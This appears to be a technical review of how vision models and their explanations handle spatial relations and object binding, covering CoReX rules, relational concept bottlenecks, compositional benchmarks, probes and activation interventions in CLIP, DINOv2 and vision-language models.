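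Ben-Yosef, Assif and colleagues (2021), in *A model for full local image interpretation*, found some of their relations by collecting patches that a standard detector wrongly classified as horse heads, then looking for relations that real horse heads have and these patches lack. One was "bridging", where an edge running through the mouth joins the upper and lower contours of the head. Across ten test images with eight elements each, the program misplaced six elements when it used the full set of relations and 29 when it used only shape, texture and relative location.

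The 2017 work also tested the relations on people. Ben-Yosef and colleagues edited minimal images to remove one property or relation while changing little else, then showed them to online workers. One edit recoloured at most four pixels to remove the dark point of a horse's eye. Others turned the image into a sketch to test whether people rely on the straight, parallel tubes of a bicycle frame. Many of the edits significantly reduced recognition. An image classifier might use different relations or none, but the same kind of edit could test it.

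### Structural concept graphs

Researchers drew graphs of parts for CNNs before CoReX. *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024) describes an "explanatory graph" whose nodes are part patterns and whose edges record which patterns activate together and how they are positioned relative to each other.

Ge, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *A Peek Into the Reasoning of Neural Networks*, trained a graph neural network to copy an image classifier. They first extracted a few important concepts for each class, such as a fire engine's ladder and grill, from patches of the training images. Before extracting them, they used a heatmap to discard the background, because with only 50 photographs of ambulances, most of the concepts came from the background. This made the concepts tidier but also removed any evidence that the classifier uses the surroundings.

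A new image gets one graph for every candidate class. The graph has a node for each of the class's concepts, with a placeholder for any that the image lacks, and edges in both directions between every pair. The network then updates each node from the others:

$$f_i' = W_1 f_i + \sum_j W_3\,\big[\,e_{ji}^{c}\,W_2 f_j,\; p_{ji}\,\big]$$

Here $f_i$ is the feature vector of concept $i$, the $W$s are learned matrices, and the square brackets join two vectors end to end. The learned weight $e_{ji}^{c}$ measures how much concept $i$ depends on concept $j$ in class $c$. The vector $p_{ji}$ starts out as the image coordinates of the two concepts. Training pushes the graph network's outputs towards the classifier's outputs on the same images.

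Ge and colleagues then trace a class score back to the nodes and edges and colour each one by its contribution. This lets them answer "why" and "why not" questions. GoogLeNet, a CNN, correctly classified a photograph of a school bus. The four main concepts and the edges between them all supported "school bus", while nearly all the concepts detected for "fire engine" counted against "fire engine". Another CNN, Xception, mistook a fire engine for an ambulance. The region around the wheels counted against "fire engine" and in favour of "ambulance".

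Ge and colleagues infer from the positive edges that the classifier has identified the correct spatial arrangement. I doubt that the edges can show this. Each message in the formula combines concept $j$'s features with the coordinates, so an edge could matter only because both concepts are present. Training also masks a randomly chosen concept, which teaches the copy how the classifier responds when a wheel is missing, but not when it is in the wrong place. A coloured arrow between "wheel" and "grill" also doesn't show whether the distance, the direction or something else about the pair mattered.

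### How CoReX turns a CNN's filters into rules

CoReX, short for "concept- and relation-based explainer", expresses relations in words. *Telling More with Concepts and Relations* (Finzel, Hilme and colleagues, 2024) uses teapots and vases as its main example. One of its rules is that an image shows a teapot if the spout is to the right of the handle. The rules come from inductive logic programming, a branch of machine learning that derives logical rules from examples. *HyDI* (2026) reviews such explanations of CNNs. It describes one method that relies on predefined visual attributes, an extension that extracts attributes automatically, and an approach that takes concepts from a CNN's intermediate output. CoReX also takes its concepts from inside the CNN.

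It treats each filter in the last convolutional layer as one concept, which gives 512 concepts for the CNN VGG16. To find out which filters mattered for an image, it passes the class score backwards through the network as "relevance":

$$R_i^{(l)} = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{k} a_{k} w_{kj}}\, R_j^{(l+1)}$$

Each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions, where an input's contribution is its activation times its weight to that unit. If a unit has relevance 10 and two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to its activation, they receive 7.5 and 2.5. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the relevance of the pixels adds up to the class score. To isolate one filter, CoReX sets the relevance of all the other filters in its layer to zero before continuing down to the pixels. This step, called concept relevance propagation, produces a heatmap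 for that filter alone. Positive relevance means that the filter supported the class, and negative relevance means that it counted against the class.

CoReX discards filters whose relevance falls below a threshold and draws a polygon around the relevant area of each remaining one. It then computes relations from the polygons. For example, A is right of B if A's centre is further right. The relations also include eight compass directions, "overlaps", "contains", "touches", "close to" and a relation for lying between two other things. CoReX has no relations for relative size, or for the parallel and continuous contours that mattered in the Ullman group's studies.

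These relations become the background facts $B$ for the rule learner. The positive examples $E^+$ are the images that the CNN classified as teapots, and the negative examples $E^-$ are those that it classified as vases. A vase that the CNN mistook for a teapot therefore counts as a teapot, as it should if the rules are to describe the CNN. The learner looks for a set of rules $H$ such that

$$B \cup H \models e \ \text{ for all } e \in E^+, \qquad B \cup H \not\models e \ \text{ for all } e \in E^-$$

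where $\models$ means "logically implies". In other words, the rules should cover every positive example and no negative one.

Finzel and colleagues mostly use a program called Aleph. It picks one positive image and writes down the most specific rule that fits it, with every relevant fact included. It then searches for a more general rule by dropping conditions, keeps a good one, removes the images that this rule covers, and starts again with another image. If it can't find a general rule for an image, it adds that image to the theory as an individual case. The teapot rule looks like this in the logic programming language Prolog:

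```
is_class(A) :-
  right_of(A, pos(A, spout), pos(A, handle)).
```

Image A belongs to the class if it has a spout to the right of a handle and both have positive relevance. Aleph's rules identify concepts only by number, and people add names like "spout" after looking at where the filters are most relevant. The teapot rule that covered the most images, "concept 27 is above concept 311", applied to 97 of 161.

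Finzel and colleagues point out that the rule about the spout holds only for teapots that face right. Other teapots need other rules. A simple way to test whether the CNN relies on the left-right order is to mirror the photograph, which nobody seems to have done with CoReX. Mirroring puts the spout to the left of the handle, so the rule no longer applies. If the CNN's teapot score hardly changes, as I would expect for objects photographed from both sides, then the CNN did not rely on that order, even though the rule correctly describes some of the photographs.

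### Fidelity and masking

Finzel and colleagues evaluated CoReX by measuring fidelity and by running a masking test. Fidelity is the proportion of images on which the rules and the CNN produce the same classification. In the masking test, they switched off filters in the CNN and measured how well it still classified, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier. They first masked only the irrelevant filters (those below the relevance threshold), and then also masked the filters named in the rules.

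The scrambled faces in the table are artificial images. In one class the eyes, nose and mouth are in their natural places, and in the other they are swapped at random. The table gives the rules for "female" for the images of men and women, and for "cancerous" for the tissue images.

| Images | Filters in the rules | Fidelity | F1, irrelevant filters masked | F1, rule filters masked too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
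| Normal and scrambled faces, CNN's training images | 44 | 0.986 | 0.992 | 0.299 |
| Normal and scrambled faces, CNN's test images | 31 | 0.998 | 0.992 | 0.669 |
| Women and men, training images | 10 | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.944 |
| Women and men, test images | 10 | 0.998 | 0.871 | 0.808 |
| Teapots and vases, training images | 10 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Colon tissue, training images | 6 | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.987 |
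| Colon tissue, test images | 7 | 0.998 | 0.937 | 0.937 |

The fidelity scores of 0.986 to 1.0 appear to come from the same images that produced the rules. "Training" and "test" refer to the CNN's data. Aleph learned a separate set of rules from each, and Finzel and colleagues report no score for images held back from the rule learner. Aleph searches for rules that agree with the examples it was given, and it may individually store examples that don't fit a general rule. A high score is therefore close to guaranteed. It shows that rules of this form can fit the CNN's answers, but not how well they would predict its answer on a new photograph.

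Finzel and colleagues also tried a different rule learner, Popper, with a limit of 30 minutes per run. Its fidelity ranged from 0.846 to 1.0 overall, but only from 0.846 to 0.890 on the scrambled faces. This is disappointing because the scrambled faces are the only dataset whose classes were designed to differ only in how the parts are arranged. Aleph's rules for the faces were also very fragmented. The broadest rule covered only 44 of 257 faces in the training images and 62 of 250 in the test images, whereas one rule should cover most of the faces if the CNN's behaviour depended only on whether the eyes are above the mouth.

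The masking test is better evidence because it involves the CNN directly. On the scrambled faces, masking the rule filters cut F1 from 0.992 to 0.299 on training images and to 0.669 on test images. Despite the higher test figure, the network may have lost the distinction completely in both cases, because a classifier that always answers "face" has an F1 of 0.667 if the two classes are about equal in size. Masking changed nothing on teapots and vases and almost nothing on colon tissue, where the CNN evidently could reach the same answers with its other filters.

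Finzel and colleagues conclude from these results that the spatial arrangement of the concepts contributes to the classifier's performance. But the masking test removes concepts and never varies the relation between them on its own. Masking a mouth filter removes "mouth" from the network wherever the mouth is, so performance would fall just as much if the rule had been "there is a mouth" or had put the mouth above the eyes. The comparison is also a little unfair because it sets relevant filters against irrelevant ones. Masking an equal number of relevant filters that no rule mentions would show whether the filters in the rules matter more than other relevant filters.

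For the faces, the dataset itself is better evidence that arrangement matters. Both classes contain eyes, a nose and a mouth, so a CNN could hardly reach an F1 of 0.992 without using their positions, unless the editing left visible traces. But the CNN might be using absolute positions rather than relations. All the faces are frontal, so it could detect that the mouth is near the bottom of the picture without comparing it to the eyes. Moving the whole face to another part of the frame would help to distinguish the two, because this changes every absolute position but not the relations.

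CoReX can also explain individual mistakes by listing the conditions of a rule that a misclassified image fails to meet. In one case, the rules missed a teapot that the CNN had recognised, because the spout was not among the most relevant concepts for that image. In another, Finzel and colleagues noticed that a rule relied on an artefact at the border of a photograph, so they banned this concept and had Aleph learn the rules again. The new rules covered all the previous examples except the one with the artefact. This is a useful way to correct an explanation, as Finzel and colleagues say, but it also means that two different sets of rules fitted the CNN's answers almost equally well, and we cannot tell from fidelity which of them, if either, describes what the CNN does.

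### What bird experts preferred

Finzel and colleagues asked four people with long experience of birds to rank explanations of a CNN that distinguished pairs of similar species. Each item, 32 on sparrows and 32 on blackbirds, came with a heatmap, a rule translated into ordinary language, a combination of the two, and an official description of the species. The experts ranked these by how useful they were for telling the birds apart.

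The experts ranked the combined explanations and the official descriptions above heatmaps or rules alone. They agreed fairly well about sparrows, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.70 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what random ranking would produce), but much less about blackbirds, with an alpha of 0.18. The preference is therefore reasonably reliable for sparrows, which were half of the items, and much less reliable for blackbirds.

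The experts ranked the official descriptions highly, even though these contain no information about the CNN. They seem to have rewarded whatever helps a person identify a bird, and a rule can do that without being faithful to the classifier. Measuring how well people understand the CNN would require asking them to predict its answers, as Tomczyk and colleagues did with IsoPartFormer.

### Explanations after CoReX

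*Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* (2025), from the group behind CoReX, again uses teapots and vases. The method takes a photograph of a teapot, finds the most similar photograph of a vase, and lists the concepts that are relevant in only one of them. The explanation has the form "a teapot rather than a vase, because it contains these concepts and lacks those". The lists are long, with a median of about 17 concepts even when they include only the most relevant quarter, and about 100 for the least relevant quarter. The explanations also no longer include relations such as "the spout is right of the handle".

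Other recent methods also leave out spatial relations. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) looks for the smallest set of concepts that guarantees a prediction if left unchanged. It treats each concept as either present or absent, so it does not test the effect of rearranging them. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes NeSyViT, which extracts logical rules from vision transformers. In the review's example, an image shows a bathroom if the model detects no refrigerator, stove or kitchen island. This rule depends on which objects are present, not on where they are. GEPC (2025) is the closest thing to a successor that still fits spatial rules to an existing classifier.

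### Relational concept bottleneck models

In work first posted in August 2023, Barbiero and colleagues put relations inside the classifier. They use predicates, which are statements with one or more blanks. "Red(v)" has one blank and "larger(u, v)" has two. Once the blanks are filled with particular objects, the model can score the statement between 0 and 1. An ordinary concept bottleneck has only predicates with one blank.

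The Tower of Hanoi task shows why this is a problem. A disc is correctly placed if the disc below it, if there is one, is larger and the disc above it, if there is one, is smaller. In one example, an ordinary bottleneck had estimated the size and height of a single disc, and it gave the disc a 0.50 chance of being correctly placed. It could hardly do better, since the answer depends on the neighbouring discs. This accounts for the ordinary bottlenecks' near-chance scores of 51 to 55 on this task. (The measure is ROC-AUC, the percentage of the time that a correctly placed disc gets a higher score than a misplaced one.)

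The relational version has the predicates "top(u, v)", meaning that $u$ lies directly on $v$, and "larger(u, v)". Its designer also writes a template, which in this case tells the model to judge disc $v$ by looking at the statements about $v$ and two other discs, $u_1$ and $u_2$. The model tries every way of filling in $u_1$ and $u_2$ and keeps the highest result:

$$y(v) = \max_{u_1,\,u_2}\ f\big(b(v, u_1, u_2)\big)$$

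where $b$ is the list of scores for those statements and $f$ combines them into one number. In the most readable version, $f$ is itself a learned logical rule. One of the rules that it learned for this task was

$$\text{correct}(v) \leftarrow \text{top}(u_1, v) \wedge \text{top}(v, u_2) \wedge \text{larger}(v, u_1) \wedge \text{larger}(u_2, v) \wedge \text{larger}(u_2, u_1)$$

Suppose a small disc A lies on a medium disc B, which lies on a large disc C, and the model has to judge B. With $u_1$ = A and $u_2$ = C, all five statements are true, and their scores might be 0.97, 0.99, 0.96, 0.98 and 0.99. A common way to compute "and" is to take the lowest score, which gives 0.96. With $u_1$ = C and $u_2$ = A, the rule requires C to lie on B. That statement might score 0.02, so the result is at most 0.02. The maximum over all combinations is 0.96.

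One successful combination is enough for a high score, so one can read the maximum as "there exists". For example, B is correctly placed because there exists a smaller disc on top of it and a larger one underneath. The maximum does not show how many combinations succeeded, so counting needs other quantifiers.

When a conclusion depends on other conclusions, the model uses message passing, a technique from graph neural networks. Every statement is a node with a score and a vector. In each round, a node collects the scores and vectors of the statements listed in its template and uses them to update its own. In an example from Barbiero and colleagues, Homer is a US citizen and Bart's father, so Bart is a US citizen. In a second round, the model could use that conclusion to infer that Bart's children are US citizens too.

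### What the Hanoi results show

Relational models scored close to 100 on the Hanoi task. When Barbiero and colleagues trained them on towers of three discs and tested them on taller ones, performance fell gradually to about 85 with seven discs. The rule above is just as valid for seven discs as for three, so it doesn't explain the drop. One likely cause is the maximum. With three discs there are nine ways to fill in $u_1$ and $u_2$ (if repeats are allowed), and with seven there are 49, which gives more chances for one wrong score to make a misplaced disc look correct.

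A model also needs a suitable way to combine relations. In a second task, the model decides who wins at rock-paper-scissors from photographs of hands. A relational model that adds up weighted scores reached 51, about the same as guessing, because whether "paper" helps depends on what the other player shows. A version with a more flexible $f$ reached 100, and the version that learns rules reached 98.8. Its rule for winning with paper is easy to read: one player shows paper and another shows rock.

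Not all the learned rules are this clear. Another published Hanoi rule requires $u_1$ and $u_2$ to lie on each other, and $v$ to be both larger and smaller than $u_2$. No real tower satisfies it, though the model that learned it scored 99.99. The model also computes each rule from the vectors before applying it to the scores, so a reader can check the rule's logic but not why the model produced it for a given disc.

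Still, these models, unlike CoReX, let researchers test whether a relation affects the answer. The models compute the answer from the score for "larger(C, B)", so researchers can change that score without changing anything else about C and B, and see whether the answer changes. Correcting such scores restored the relational models' performance on the corrupted Hanoi images, which is direct evidence that the relations affect the answer.

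A relational bottleneck explains only its own answers, so training one on teapots would reveal nothing about how an existing VGG16 recognises them. It also needs more human input than an ordinary classifier. Someone has to write the templates, which Barbiero and colleagues list as a limitation, along with poor scaling to very large domains, where the number of candidate relations grows quickly. The predicates also need labelled examples, though not always many. With only five labels per predicate, the rule-learning version still scored 90.6 on the Hanoi task. However, the Hanoi images are simple computer drawings of discs, where finding the objects is easy. In an ordinary photograph, a model has to find the spout and the handle before it can compare their positions.

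### Newer relational models

*Concept Graph Convolutions* (2026) found that relational bottlenecks were more accurate overall than its own method on graph data, such as molecules, but criticized them for making only part of the model interpretable. This criticism seems fair for images too, since a person can read the rule that uses "larger" but not the network that computes "larger" from the pixels.

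Several later bottleneck models are described as "relational" or "graph" models, but the relations they learn are between concepts across a whole dataset, not between parts in a single image. *Graph Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) learns a graph of how strongly concepts depend on one another. *ReCBM* (2026) learns three tables that record which concepts tend to occur together, which imply others, and which exclude each other. For example, "wheel" and "handlebar" occur together in photographs of bicycles, even when the bicycle is lying in pieces. Such relations can correct a doubtful presence score, but they can't express that the bicycle is in pieces.

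To express a spatial relation, a model needs separate objects or parts that it can compare. *Object Centric Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) assigns concepts to individual objects instead of to the whole image, but leaves relations between the objects to future work. *Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks* (2026) learns logical rules with variables directly from images, without labels for the symbols. The method works well on Kandinsky patterns, artificial pictures made of simple shapes, but the paper also leaves rules with spatial information to future work.

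Two models from autumn 2026 reduce the need for people to write the rules or the predicates. In *Think-Verify-Revise* (2026), a vision-language model proposes a logical rule. A separate CNN turns each object in the image into a vector, and a network built from the rule uses these vectors to compute how true the rule is. This check is useful because it does not rely on the model that proposed the rule. But the rule is a hypothesis about the images, so a high score would not show that another classifier follows it.

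*Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (November 2026) criticizes earlier systems of this kind for mostly relying on symbols declared in advance. Its model learns the predicates from the task's labels alone. This removes a good deal of manual work, but a learned predicate has no name. Someone has to look at examples, as with the entries of a sparse autoencoder, and decide whether it means "left of", "larger than" or something for which there is no convenient word.

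## Whether vision models represent relations and bindings

CoReX's rules fit a classifier's answers, but the classifier may not compute relations such as "the spout is right of the handle". Tests that change only the arrangement, and edits to the model's activations, give better evidence of whether it does. Most of this evidence concerns vision transformers and vision-language models, which process images and text together, rather than the CNNs that CoReX explains.

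Webb, Frankland and colleagues (2023), in *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction*, call a task relational if the values of some function $r(x_i, x_j)$ for all pairs of objects contain all the information in the input about the answer. Judging whether two shapes match is relational, because only the result of the comparison matters. Recognising a bicycle is not, because a handlebar alone is good evidence of one, so a classifier could do well on bicycles without computing any relations.

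A model also needs binding, which means keeping track of which property belongs to which object. If it records only that an image contains red, blue, a square and a circle, it cannot distinguish a red square and a blue circle from a blue square and a red circle. Psychologists call this the binding problem. Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) recount in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* that people often make binding errors when they have to judge an image very quickly, and that they avoid these errors by attending to one object at a time.

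### Same words, different arrangement

Compositional tests use a model's outputs to check whether it represents relations and bindings. They compare images or captions that contain the same elements in different arrangements. For example, "a horse eating grass" and "grass eating a horse" contain the same words, but only the first describes a photograph of a horse grazing. A model that treats a caption as an unordered bag of words gives both the same score.

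Winoground, which Thrush and colleagues released in 2022, has 400 examples of this kind. Each consists of two images and two captions, and the captions use the same words in a different order. *BEiTScore* (2026) describes the three usual measures. The text score checks whether a model picks the right caption for an image, the image score whether it picks the right image for a caption, and the group score whether it gets every combination right. If $s_{ij}$ is the model's score for image $i$ with caption $j$, the group score requires

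$$s_{11} > s_{12}, \quad s_{11} > s_{21}, \quad s_{22} > s_{12}, \quad s_{22} > s_{21}$$

The two correct pairings must have the two highest scores of the four. Random scores meet this condition one time in six, or 16.7%, and people meet it an estimated 85.5% of the time. According to *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), CLIP and other leading models of the time scored below 10%, often because they identified the right objects but swapped their roles.

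A bag-of-words model should do worse than guessing. Suppose both captions score almost exactly 0.30 with the first image and 0.25 with the second. The second caption then fits the wrong image better, so the model fails the example every time.

Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, argue that the group score underestimates what models can do. Their alternative requires only that the correct matching have the higher total, $s_{11} + s_{22} > s_{12} + s_{21}$, which random scores achieve half the time. Under this measure, the score of SigLIP-B16, a model similar to CLIP, rose from 10.25% to 67%, and that of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rose from 69.75% to 91.38%.

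Zhu and colleagues present the last figure as the first result above the human estimate. The comparison is uneven, because the human figure is a group score, while the model's figure comes from a looser measure that relies on each caption belonging to exactly one image. On the group score, GPT-4.1 was still about 16 points behind people, though far ahead of anything a bag of words could achieve. Its group score on ColorSwap, where the captions swap the colours of objects, was 91.08%. Zhu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 because their method needs output probabilities, which were not available from GPT-5 at the time. Newer models may well do better.

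These models became known as "bags of words" through ARO, a larger test of attributes, relations and word order that Yuksekgonul and colleagues introduced in 2023. SugarCrepe, from the same year, showed that a model could pass some of the existing tests without using the image. For example, a language model can reject a caption that says the grass is eating the horse because it is implausible. SugarCrepe therefore uses wrong captions that are fluent and sensible.

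Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) report scores on both tests in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*. The scores in the table are percentages, and guessing would give 50 in every column. NegCLIP is a version of CLIP that Yuksekgonul and colleagues fine-tuned with shuffled captions as wrong answers.

| Model | ARO, attributes | ARO, relations | SugarCrepe, added concept | SugarCrepe, replaced concept | SugarCrepe, swapped concepts |
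|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 63 | 63 | 73 | 80 | 62 |
| NegCLIP | 71 | 81 | 87 | 85 | 75 |
| CLIP with a linear map on its text vectors | 69 | 82 | 81 | 82 | 74 |

CLIP scores lowest on SugarCrepe when concepts in the caption are swapped. A bag-of-words model would be expected to do the same, because a swap only rearranges the words, while adding or replacing a concept changes which words are in the caption.

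### Binding inside CLIP

CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text. Each produces a single vector, and the inner product of the two is the matching score. Poor performance on swapped captions could mean that the encoders lose the binding, or that they keep it but the inner product fails to compare it. Koishigarina and colleagues tried to distinguish these two cases.

CLIP was tested on artificial scenes with two objects, such as a blue cylinder and a red cube. When it had to choose between the correct caption and one with the colours swapped, it was right 58% of the time on held-out scenes from CLEVR, a dataset of simple coloured shapes. A linear probe was then trained for each shape to predict its colour from the vector of either the image encoder or the text encoder alone. On CLEVR, the probes were right 96% of the time for images and 100% for text. No combination of colour and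 shape in the test scenes had appeared in training, so the probes could not succeed by memorising them.

They also tested rendered scenes of animals. In an existing dataset, the animal on the left was always blue or grass-textured, so a probe could have predicted the answer from position. They built a version without this pattern, and the image probes still scored 95%.

Guessing among eight colours gives 12.5% accuracy, but this baseline is too low, because a probe that detected only which two colours a scene contained would be right half the time. Koishigarina and colleagues also trained encoders to recognise colours without linking them to objects, and probes on these still scored 66% for images and 85% for text. CLIP's perfect text score is therefore only 15 points higher than that of an encoder trained as a bag of words. The 30-point difference for images is more convincing evidence that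 CLIP links colours to objects.

A visual search test supports the image result. The task is to detect a single red sphere among many green spheres and red cubes. A linear classifier on CLIP's image vector was right more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects, while matching the image to captions did no better than chance. Some information is lost in crowded scenes, since the colour probes' accuracy fell to about 60% as the number of objects grew.

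To test whether the comparison is at fault, Koishigarina and colleagues left both encoders unchanged and inserted a matrix $A$ into the matching score:

$$\langle f_{\text{image}}(x),\; A\, f_{\text{text}}(t) \rangle$$

Here $x$ is the image and $t$ is the caption. Training the linear map $A$ with swapped captions as wrong answers raised accuracy on CLEVR from 58% to 95%. Because a linear map cannot add information to the vectors, they must already have contained the binding.

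The probe results suggest that CLIP could not use the binding information because its image and text vectors carried it along different directions. Those directions had a cosine similarity of 0.20, which the map raised to 0.75. If "the cube is red" lies along one direction for images and an almost unrelated one for text, agreement between the two adds little to their inner product. The map also makes CLIP slightly worse at classifying single objects.

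When a CLIP classifier scores an image against a list of class descriptions, a probe on the image vector could show that the cube is red even though the score barely depends on whether the red belongs to the cube or the cylinder. Adding the map would make "because the cube is red" a better explanation of the score without changing the image vector.

### Which patches belong to one object

A single vector for the whole image does not show how a model groups parts. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) tested whether a probe could predict from two patch tokens if the patches belong to the same object. They used ADE20K, a dataset of photographs in which people have outlined individual objects.

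A linear probe is badly suited to this, because it adds up a separate score for each patch. Suppose that patches of object A score $a$ and patches of object B score $b$. A pair from A gets $2a$, a pair from B gets $2b$, and a mixed pair gets $a + b$, which is halfway between. The mixed pair can never score lower than both of the others. Li and colleagues therefore used a probe that multiplies features of the two tokens $x$ and $y$:

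$$P(\text{same object}) = \sigma\big(x^\top W_1^\top W_2\, y + b\big)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, and $W_1$, $W_2$ and $b$ are learned. Attention compares tokens in much the same way, so a transformer could in principle use this signal to decide where each token should gather information.

DINOv2-Large had the best accuracy, at 90.2%. Always answering "different" would give 72.6%, since most pairs of patches come from different objects. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels reached 84.2%, CLIP reached 82.9%, and MAE, which is trained to fill in hidden patches, reached only 76.3%. All four have much the same architecture, so the signal seems to depend on how a model is trained.

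The probe also beat one that only recognised each patch's class and checked whether the classes matched. This suggests that the tokens distinguish individual objects, but the distinction weakens deeper in the network. In a test image with three red cars and a red boat, the middle layers of DINOv2 grouped the patches of each car, while later layers increasingly grouped the cars together.

Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, showed in October that the headline accuracy hides a strong dependence on distance. For two patches of the same object that are $d$ patches apart, the probability that the probe assigns to "same object" follows

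$$P(\text{same} \mid d) = a\,e^{-d/\lambda} + c$$

With DINOv3 on photographs of everyday scenes from the COCO dataset, it fell from 0.69 for the nearest pairs to 0.44 for those more than 15 patches apart. The fitted values were $\lambda \approx 5.5$ and $c \approx 0.43$, so the part above the floor $c$ halves roughly every four patches. The length scale varied with the probe and with how Singal grouped the distances, but the decline appeared with three kinds of probe and also in CLIP.

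Some decline is unsurprising because neighbouring patches tend to look alike, but similarity between features does not explain everything. The probe was 12 to 13 points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes, while a simple similarity measure showed a gap of only 5 to 6 points. The signal is therefore less reliable for an image of two bicycles side by side, where an explanation must match each wheel to its frame.

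Singal also found that the probe grouped a patch on a part, such as a mug's handle, with the rest of the mug as readily as it grouped two patches from the whole. The signal can show that a handle belongs to a mug, but not how the two are arranged.

Singal used only probes, whereas Li and colleagues also changed the signal. They used the probe to isolate a binding component in each token at layer 18 of DINOv2, then shuffled these components among the patches. With retrained segmentation heads, the score for outlining individual objects fell from 35.1 to 28.2. Giving all the patches of an object the same averaged component raised the score to 37.0. These results suggest that the component helps separate objects, although scrambling any comparable part of the tokens might also lower the score. Li and colleagues say that they do not establish a causal link between binding and performance. They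 tested segmentation but not classification, and a classifier that relies on texture and a few parts might ignore the signal.

### Decodable information and used information

A small example shows how a probe can be accurate while the model ignores what it reads. Let $a$ be the activations at some layer, and suppose that the rest of the model computes a class score $w \cdot a$. A probe recovers a relation from the same activations as $u \cdot a$. Adding a small amount $\delta$ of the probe's direction changes the class score by

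$$w \cdot (a + \delta u) - w \cdot a = \delta\,(w \cdot u)$$

If $w$ and $u$ are perpendicular, the change is zero no matter how accurate the probe is. TCAV's sensitivity is the same quantity, computed for a real network with a very small $\delta$. Real networks are nonlinear, so researchers also make larger edits and observe the output.

The most informative edit is an interchange intervention. Researchers run the model on two images that differ in one respect, such as which object is on the left, then copy selected activations from the second run into the first. If the answer changes to the correct one for the second image, those activations carried the difference to the output.

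Such an experiment needs a control, because a large enough edit in any direction may change the model's answer. An edit that doesn't change the answer is also hard to interpret, because the model may ignore the relation or may hold another copy of it in activations that the researchers didn't edit.

### Same-or-different judgements

Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) combined probes with interventions in *Beyond the Doors of Perception*. They fine-tuned vision transformers to decide whether two objects had the same colour and shape, using 16 colours and 16 shapes. In a harder task, the model sees two pairs of objects and must decide whether both pairs show the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. Models that started from CLIP or DINOv2 reached at least 97% accuracy on held-out images in both tasks.

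Processing in the CLIP model fell into two stages. Attention within each object peaked at layer 3, and attention between the two objects of a pair peaked at layer 5 or 6. In the harder task, attention between the pairs followed. A person might work through the problem in the same order, but attention patterns alone do not show what information passes between tokens.

Lepori and colleagues looked for separate subspaces of the activations that held colour and shape. They took two objects that differed only in colour and replaced the colour part of one object's tokens with the colour part from another image, so that the colours matched. In the early layers, this changed the model's answer from "different" to "same" without disturbing the shape. From layer 5 onwards, the edits did no better than chance.

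They also tested whether the model had merely memorised pairs of colours and shapes, by giving both objects the same invented colour vector and checking whether the answer became "same". Vectors made by adding two real ones worked well, blends of two worked less well, and random vectors failed. The model's comparison therefore extends somewhat beyond the training objects, but it is not fully general.

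The difference between information that can be decoded from the model and information the model uses is clearest in the harder task. From about layer 5 onward, a linear probe could tell almost perfectly whether a pair was "same" or "different". Lepori and colleagues then added the probe's "different" direction to the tokens of a matching pair. At layer 5, this reliably made the model behave as if the pair did not match. In deeper layers, it worked much less often, even though the probe was just as accurate. Adding the "same" direction to a pair that already matched had little effect, so the layer 5 result was probably not due to general disruption.

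The interventions suggest that the model mostly stops relying on these tokens after layer 5, although a researcher who had only the probe might conclude that it uses them to hold the judgement up to the last layer. By then, the objects' tokens attend almost entirely to background tokens, and Lepori and colleagues suggest that the processing has moved to the background tokens.

Not every transformer learned these stages. One trained from scratch on the simpler task reached only 77% accuracy, and on the harder task it stayed at chance. Two extra training objectives helped, one encouraging separate codes for colour and shape and the other encouraging the right order of attention. Neither was enough by itself, but with both, accuracy on the harder task rose to 94%, or 77% for combinations of colour and shape that were not in the training data.

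These results show that some vision transformers can learn to compute whether two things are the same when trained on a task that requires it. But a classifier trained on object labels might never compare a bicycle's two wheels, because nothing in its training requires it to.

### Spatial relations in vision-language models

A typical vision-language model passes an image through a vision encoder and feeds the resulting tokens to a language model along with a question. Researchers can therefore ask about a relation directly and test whether editing the activations changes the answer.

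Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, examined how Qwen2-VL-7B names the colour of a particular shape. They found that the model first locates the shape and then uses its position to retrieve the colour. They call the vector for a location a position ID because it is largely independent of what is at that location.

To test this, they edited the keys of the image patches, which are the vectors that determine how strongly other tokens attend to each patch. They calculated the average difference between the keys at two positions and used it to swap the position IDs of two objects. In layers 21 to 28, the edit was 93 to 99% effective at making the model give the other object's colour. Here the model uses location to bind colour to shape.

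Binding errors were more common when objects shared colours and shapes. In a four-by-four grid, accuracy at naming the missing object fell from 79% with distinctive objects to 59% with similar ones. The position IDs were also weaker with similar objects. Replacing them with averages from the images with distinctive objects raised accuracy to 70%, so weak position IDs explain about half of the loss.

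In *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar code in 11 models. They placed an object at different points in a grid, recorded the activations at the object's name in the question, and subtracted the average over all positions. Averaging the results over many objects gave them a "spatial ID" for each location. Adding the ID for the opposite side to the activations at a word such as "bottle" reversed the model's left-or-right judgement in about 64% of cases (the median across models), compared with 29.5% for random vectors of the same size.

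The difference is large, but Kang and colleagues scaled the vectors to five times the size of the activations they were changing, and the high rate for random vectors shows how disruptive this was. They also ran a gentler experiment that supports their conclusion, swapping activations between the runs for a photograph and its mirror image. Swapping the image tokens affected the answer mainly in early layers, while swapping only the object words affected it in a narrow band of middle layers. Position information thus appears to move from the image tokens to the object words.

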